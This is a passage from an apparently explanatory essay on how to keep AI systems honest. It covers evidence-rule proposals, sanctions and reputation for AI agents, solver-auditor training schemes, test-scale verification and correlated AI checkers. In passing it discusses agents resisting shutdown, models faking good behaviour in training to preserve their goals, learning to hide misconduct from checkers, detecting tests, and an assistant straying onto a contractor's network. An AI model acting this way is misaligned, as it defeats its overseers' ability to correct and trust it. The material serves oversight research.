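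In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought that term was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Its new draft covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain why the system is reliable, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests, which could supply the error rates that judges lacked for hair comparison.

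The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had thought it a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process in that sense. Bellin argues that the rule's many exceptions would help judges decide which AI evidence to admit.

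Neither change is close to being adopted. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 in any form was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

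## What AI systems lack that human experts have, and what could replace it

An expert witness who lies risks prison, and an auditor who covers up a fraud may never work again. An AI system that gives a false answer faces neither risk. Overseers have relied on sanctions, reputation and repeated dealings to compensate for weak checks on expert work. If these do not affect how an AI system behaves, designers will have to build a substitute.

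### Would a fine or a prison sentence deter an AI agent?

Fines and prison deter people because people want money and freedom. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an AI agent wants neither by default. It pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue, and disgrace wouldn't obviously deter it either. People can still dismiss an AI agent by shutting it down, but that may be disruptive if the agent is running something important, and a capable enough agent might resist.

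Designers could try to give an agent something to lose, but Kolt thinks this may backfire. An agent that cares about its own money has a reason to put itself ahead of its client, a conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to control. An agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main protections people have. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence. If a customer service agent misstates a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar, the threat of a fine would not have prevented the mistake. Such threats don't prevent people's honest mistakes either. Most of the FBI's hair examiners, for example, probably believed their own testimony.

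*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents can be deterred. Agents already adjust their plans when an option is blocked or has drawbacks, for example by switching to another tool when one is slow. Almost any goal also takes computing power, which costs money, so an agent that stands to lose either has a reason to obey the law, even if it cares about money only as a means. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal consequences change. This suggests that models can take a stated penalty into account, but not that they would do so when they expect nobody to notice.

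The two views fit different systems. An agent that spends an afternoon planning a poetry reading with its user's money has nothing of its own for a court to confiscate. A court could confiscate the funds of a long-running agent that has its own, but that kind of agent also worries Kolt. AI safety researchers usually regard the tendency to acquire resources as a danger, while Arbel and colleagues want to use it as leverage, which works only as long as courts can take the resources away.

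Some sanctions protect people even if they don't deter the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests that designers could take away an agent's tools or memory, or exclude it from valuable work temporarily or permanently. This protects others just as striking off a dangerous doctor protects patients, whether or not it frightens other doctors.

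Designers can also lower an agent's score while it is learning. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without agreeing to. The programs almost stopped doing this when the researchers added a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. But the simulation could detect and penalize every high price automatically. In most real cases, it is much harder to tell which of several interacting agents caused the harm.

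### A reputation that can be thrown away

Reputation kept sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's market partly because a firm caught cheating could not return under another name. AI agents can easily return under new names. For example, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain gives each agent a public identity that customers can attach ratings to, but doesn't tie that identity to a known person.

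Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when such an agent would stay honest. In each period of their model, the agent either does the work it promised or steals part of what customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new reputation. The agent's choice depends on:

- v, the value of the business that customers entrust to it;
- f, the share of v that it earns as a fee, and t, the share that it could steal;
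- c, the cost of doing good work, and k, the cost of starting again;
- K, the value of continuing next period with its old reputation, and N, the value of continuing after a theft;
- d, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period.

The agent stays honest if

fv − c + dK ≥ tv − k + dN.

The left side is the value of honest work and the right side is the value of theft. In the earlier deterrence formula, an expert who got caught lost her whole future premium. This agent loses only the difference between K and N, which shrinks to zero if it can soon earn as much under a new identity as under the old one.

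Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of business a month, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70%. It values next month's dollar at 95 cents. In the simplest version of the model, reputations barely change from month to month and good work costs nothing. Honest work is then worth $600 a month indefinitely, or $12,000 today. A theft brings in $7,000, so the agent stays honest if nobody would hire it afterwards.

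But if new identities are free and each attracts just $400 of business, the agent can steal another $280 every month. These later thefts are worth $5,320 today, which raises the total for cheating to $12,320, more than honest work is worth. A $20 charge for each new identity would reduce that total to $11,920, which is less than honest work is worth.

A better reputation can make an agent either more or less trustworthy, because customers entrust more to it. In this example, each extra dollar of monthly business adds $1.20 to the value of honest work and 70 cents to the value of theft. With a 3% fee, it would add only 60 cents to the value of honest work, so the temptation to steal would grow with the agent's reputation. Jia Tan's good reputation similarly gave the attacker the access needed to put a backdoor into xz.

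Gatta and colleagues find that a market deters theft better if a cheat has to start again with no reputation than if it keeps part of its old one. A market can also demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. However, deposits tie up money, which makes honest work less profitable. In the model, honest agents respond by putting less effort into quality.

The model assumes that the agent wants income, so it describes a person who runs agents under disposable names better than it describes the agents themselves. Nobody can hold that person to account without first identifying them. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents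 no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so anyone harmed by an action could trace it to the entity and its owners. An AI manager could give other AI systems limited permission to act for the entity. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to choose these systems carefully, because the entity could lose its resources through a bad choice. Entities whose managers chose badly would tend to go out of business.

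The law would probably have to make A-corps compulsory, as Arbel and colleagues recognize, since people who use AI have a reason to keep its actions hard to trace. The law would also have to stop owners from closing one A-corp after a fraud and opening another, or they could discard a company name as easily as any other identity.

Some agents may have no owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They find a precedent in maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software, provided the agent has a stable address where the authorities can find it. Unlike a ship, though, an agent may have copies elsewhere.

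### What continues between sessions, copies and versions

Repeated dealings restrain a human expert because the same person who cheats today will want work tomorrow. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of that person. A language model usually carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it saves notes. Thousands of copies may be working at once, and if one cheats, the others can keep working. The developer may replace the model within months, even if it has behaved well. If a model knew this and cared about its future work, it would have little reason to stay honest even before it was replaced, like Klein and Leffler's seller with a known final date.

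Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, so a court has to punish both to deter them. Whether punishing one copy of a model deters the others likewise depends on the copies' goals. Ending a single conversation barely matters if all the copies share one goal. If each copy's only goal is to finish its own task, ending its conversation defeats that goal completely, and keeping the model in storage doesn't make up for it.

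The developer continues from one version to the next and loses money if customers leave, but it may not have the same aims as the system that cheated. A developer can also obscure the connection between versions. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a company that changes 1% of a sanctioned model's settings and releases it under a new name. Nobody has agreed on how much a model must change before it counts as a different one.

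Copying helps the overseer in one way, because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a fault in one is evidence about all of them. A company that finds one copy falsifying records can withdraw every copy, whereas a hospital that catches a surgeon doing so learns little about its other surgeons.

### An auditor that gains by finding faults

Perhaps AI systems can do without the careers, bank accounts and fear of prison that help keep human experts honest, as long as training makes honest answers more likely. Human institutions have to work with the motives people already have, including an auditor's wish to keep a client. The designer of an AI auditor can choose what to reward it for, keep its rewards separate from those of the system it audits, and test the arrangement many thousands of times before relying on it.

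*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea from Becker's work on crime. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the auditor, either accepts the answer or calls for a closer review, such as a debate before a judge. In the basic version, the review always reaches the right verdict.

| Answer | Auditor's choice | What the solver gets | What the auditor gets |
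|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Accepts | Normal reward | Nothing |
| Honest | Calls for review | Normal reward | Pays for the review and a penalty for the false alarm |
| Misleading | Accepts | Normal reward and the benefit of cheating | Nothing |
| Misleading | Calls for review | Penalty, but keeps the benefit of cheating | Reward for the catch, minus the cost of the review |

Let a be the chance that the auditor calls for a review, D the difference between the solver's normal reward and its penalty, and b the benefit of cheating. Honesty pays for the solver if aD ≥ b, which is the deterrence formula again. If h is the share of honest answers, calling for a review pays for the auditor if

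(1 − h) × reward for a catch > h × penalty for a false alarm + cost of a review.

With a reward of 10, a false alarm penalty of 2 and a review cost of 1, the auditor gains from reviewing only while fewer than 75% of answers are honest. Above that level, the auditor does better by accepting everything, so the solver can cheat without being caught, which gives the auditor a reason to start reviewing again.

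The two sides balance when 75% of answers are honest and the auditor reviews just often enough to deter the solver. If b is 2 and the solver's penalty, D, is 10, the auditor reviews 20% of answers. Doubling D to 20 halves the review rate to 10% but leaves honesty at 75%, so a harsher penalty mostly reduces the auditor's work. To raise honesty to 90%, the designer would have to increase the auditor's reward for catching a dishonest answer from 10 to 28.

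Random review can also keep the auditor working. In the basic model, the auditor loses nothing by staying silent, even when it misses a fault. Suppose a judge also examines a random 10% of the answers the auditor accepted, and the auditor loses 180 points for each fault the judge finds. The auditor then loses an average of 18 points for each misleading answer it accepts. This affects its choice as much as raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 28 would, so it has no reason to stay silent until 90% of answers are honest. The rechecks in Gujarat worked similarly, because auditors knew that someone might repeat any of their measurements. Random selection also makes it harder for the solver and auditor to collude, since neither can choose which answers the judge will see.

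The scheme can make a good judge's limited time go further, but it can't replace the judge. Agarwal and colleagues show that when verdicts are unreliable, deterrence is proportional to the difference between how often the judge condemns misleading answers and how often the judge condemns honest ones. A judge who condemns 60% of misleading answers and 50% of honest ones provides a tenth of the deterrence of a perfect judge. If the judge can't tell the two kinds of answer apart at all, no penalty is large enough to deter misleading ones.

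Training may also never settle at the balance point, because each model keeps adapting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that adjusted the rewards during training. They tested this on programming problems with a small model from the Qwen family. The solver could write a program or decline to answer, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. With the controller, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%. With fixed rewards the share stayed at about 60%, and a solver trained without an auditor ended at 62.2%.

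On 400 new problems, the controller's solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once and note that programming is unusually easy to check. Their tests caught every wrong program, including those the auditor missed. They warn that real systems are more complicated and still need other safeguards, such as limits on what a model can access.

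### Is training a punishment?

The solver in this experiment didn't have to know about its penalties or fear them. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something if training makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Ordinary deterrence works differently, because an employee who foresees a penalty can refrain from fraud without ever having committed it. Training changes a model in response to what it has already done, and the change depends on which faults somebody caught.

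For example, suppose a model bluffs 100 times and a checker catches it 10 times. Each uncaught bluff earns one point, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. If each caught bluff loses 20 points, the model loses 110 points overall by bluffing, so training discourages it. If each caught bluff loses only five points, the model gains 40 points overall, so training encourages bluffing. As with deterrence, a large enough penalty can make up for a low rate of detection.

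Penalizing detected misconduct can teach a model to conceal it. If the checker catches only clumsy bluffs, training will discourage those and reward subtle ones, whatever the size of the penalty. Staff at HealthSouth exploited a similar gap in their auditors' checks, but they had to know what the auditors looked at, whereas a model can find such a gap by trial and error, without any plan to deceive.

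When training works well, it is more like moral education than punishment, because the model behaves honestly even where nobody checks. But it is hard to tell whether the model has learned honesty or something narrower. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room, which may learn not to urinate anywhere indoors or may learn only to avoid the living room.

Training could become a punishment in the ordinary sense if a model foresaw it and acted to preserve its current goals. Such a model would have a reason to behave well during training to avoid being changed, and then act differently afterwards. Its good record would be no better evidence of its later behavior than Jia Tan's useful patches were before the XZ Utils backdoor.

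### Making the developer answer for it

Even if an AI system has nothing to lose, a court can fine its developer, customers can leave, and investors can sell their shares. Kolt suggests placing liability on those who are best able to prevent the harm and have the resources to pay for it. These could include the companies that built the agent, offered it to the public or used it. The law already holds employers responsible for carelessly choosing, training or supervising workers, and Kolt thinks a similar rule could apply to AI.

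Although an AI system has no reputation of its own to protect, its developer's fear of a damaged reputation may work in the same direction, because developers sell to many customers over many years. Kolt cites the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that AI producers may be very sensitive to their reputations and might train their systems accordingly.

But existing law is poorly suited to AI agents. Courts are less likely to hold someone responsible for an agent he doesn't control. If they applied this rule to AI, companies could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. Liability for negligence also usually covers only foreseeable harm, while AI agents often do things nobody foresaw. When several companies contribute to a system, each can blame the others. Kolt also fears that raising the standard for specialized agents could lead wealthy developers to stop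 building them and leave the work to smaller companies that make less reliable products.

The responsible party may also be abroad, dead or, as in Shavell's model, unable to pay. Even a rich and careful company may be unable to prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare such a company to a shop whose employee secretly plans a murder. The employee can easily prevent the killing by not committing it, but the employer may have no way of knowing about the plan.

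Reputation also works poorly when the people harmed are not the ones who choose the supplier, as with Arthur Andersen's audits. An AI agent may harm people who never bought it, and the customers it serves well may stay. Customers also can't punish failures they haven't heard about. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, the company's public record was a poor guide to how often it had lost control of its agents.

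Liability gives a developer a stronger reason to check its AI systems, but it doesn't make their work easier to check. A company that can't tell a sound safety argument from a subtly flawed one still won't be able to, even if a mistake would bankrupt it. Liability may usefully make the company more careful, leading it to delay a release or buy better tests, but the company will still need work it can examine.

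### Experiments that nobody could run on a person

A developer can rerun an AI system's past decisions under different conditions, which no employer can do with an accountant. If the developer saves the system's exact state before a decision, it can run that decision again a thousand times. It can also change one detail, such as a message saying that nobody will review the work, and see whether the answer changes.

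Developers can also test on a scale that would be impossible with people. If a model cheats on none of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks with known answers, the developer can be about 95% confident that it cheats on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of that kind (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Human institutions rarely have such a precise estimate. But this one holds only if the real work resembles the tests and the model can't tell them apart. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested.

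Kolt lists several other advantages. AI agents can keep detailed records of everything they do, and developers can often read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts. Researchers have also deliberately built deceptive models to test whether safety methods would correct them, much as Godlee's team planted errors in a medical paper. The same test on human experts would require training people to be dishonest and then trying to reform them.

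Kolt warns that the written reasoning may not match what produced the decision. It can also run to thousands of words for a single action. Researchers can also examine some of a model's internal activity, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, but they can interpret only part of it. Outsiders usually see much less than the developer does, so regulators and independent auditors benefit from these methods only if the company grants access or the law requires it.

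### When the checkers have the same blind spot

People can't read all these records and test results, so other AI systems will do much of the checking. They can work as fast as the systems they check, and a developer can run as many as it can afford. But as with referees, extra checkers help only if they catch faults that the others miss.

Two experiments described earlier suggest that copies of a model are poor at catching one another's errors. Carro and colleagues found that panels of identical AI judges, unlike mixed panels, abandoned correct minority opinions more readily than wrong ones. In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, verifiers as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Neither experiment directly measured how many errors a checker shares with the system it checks, which an overseer would need to know before relying on the pair.

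Using models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text, and different origins don't guarantee protection against an attacker. For example, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two Lean checkers by exploiting a separate bug in each.

Agarwal and colleagues note that when more auditors are added, each may leave the work to the others, or one false alarm may set off more. They suggest rewarding an auditor only for objections that help the judge reach a correct verdict, but admit that those objections may be hard to identify.

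An overseer can look for shared blind spots by planting faults in the work and counting how many get past every checker. This works only for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to plant. To find other kinds, people would have to examine a random sample of the work that every AI checker has accepted, and be able to recognize the faults in it.
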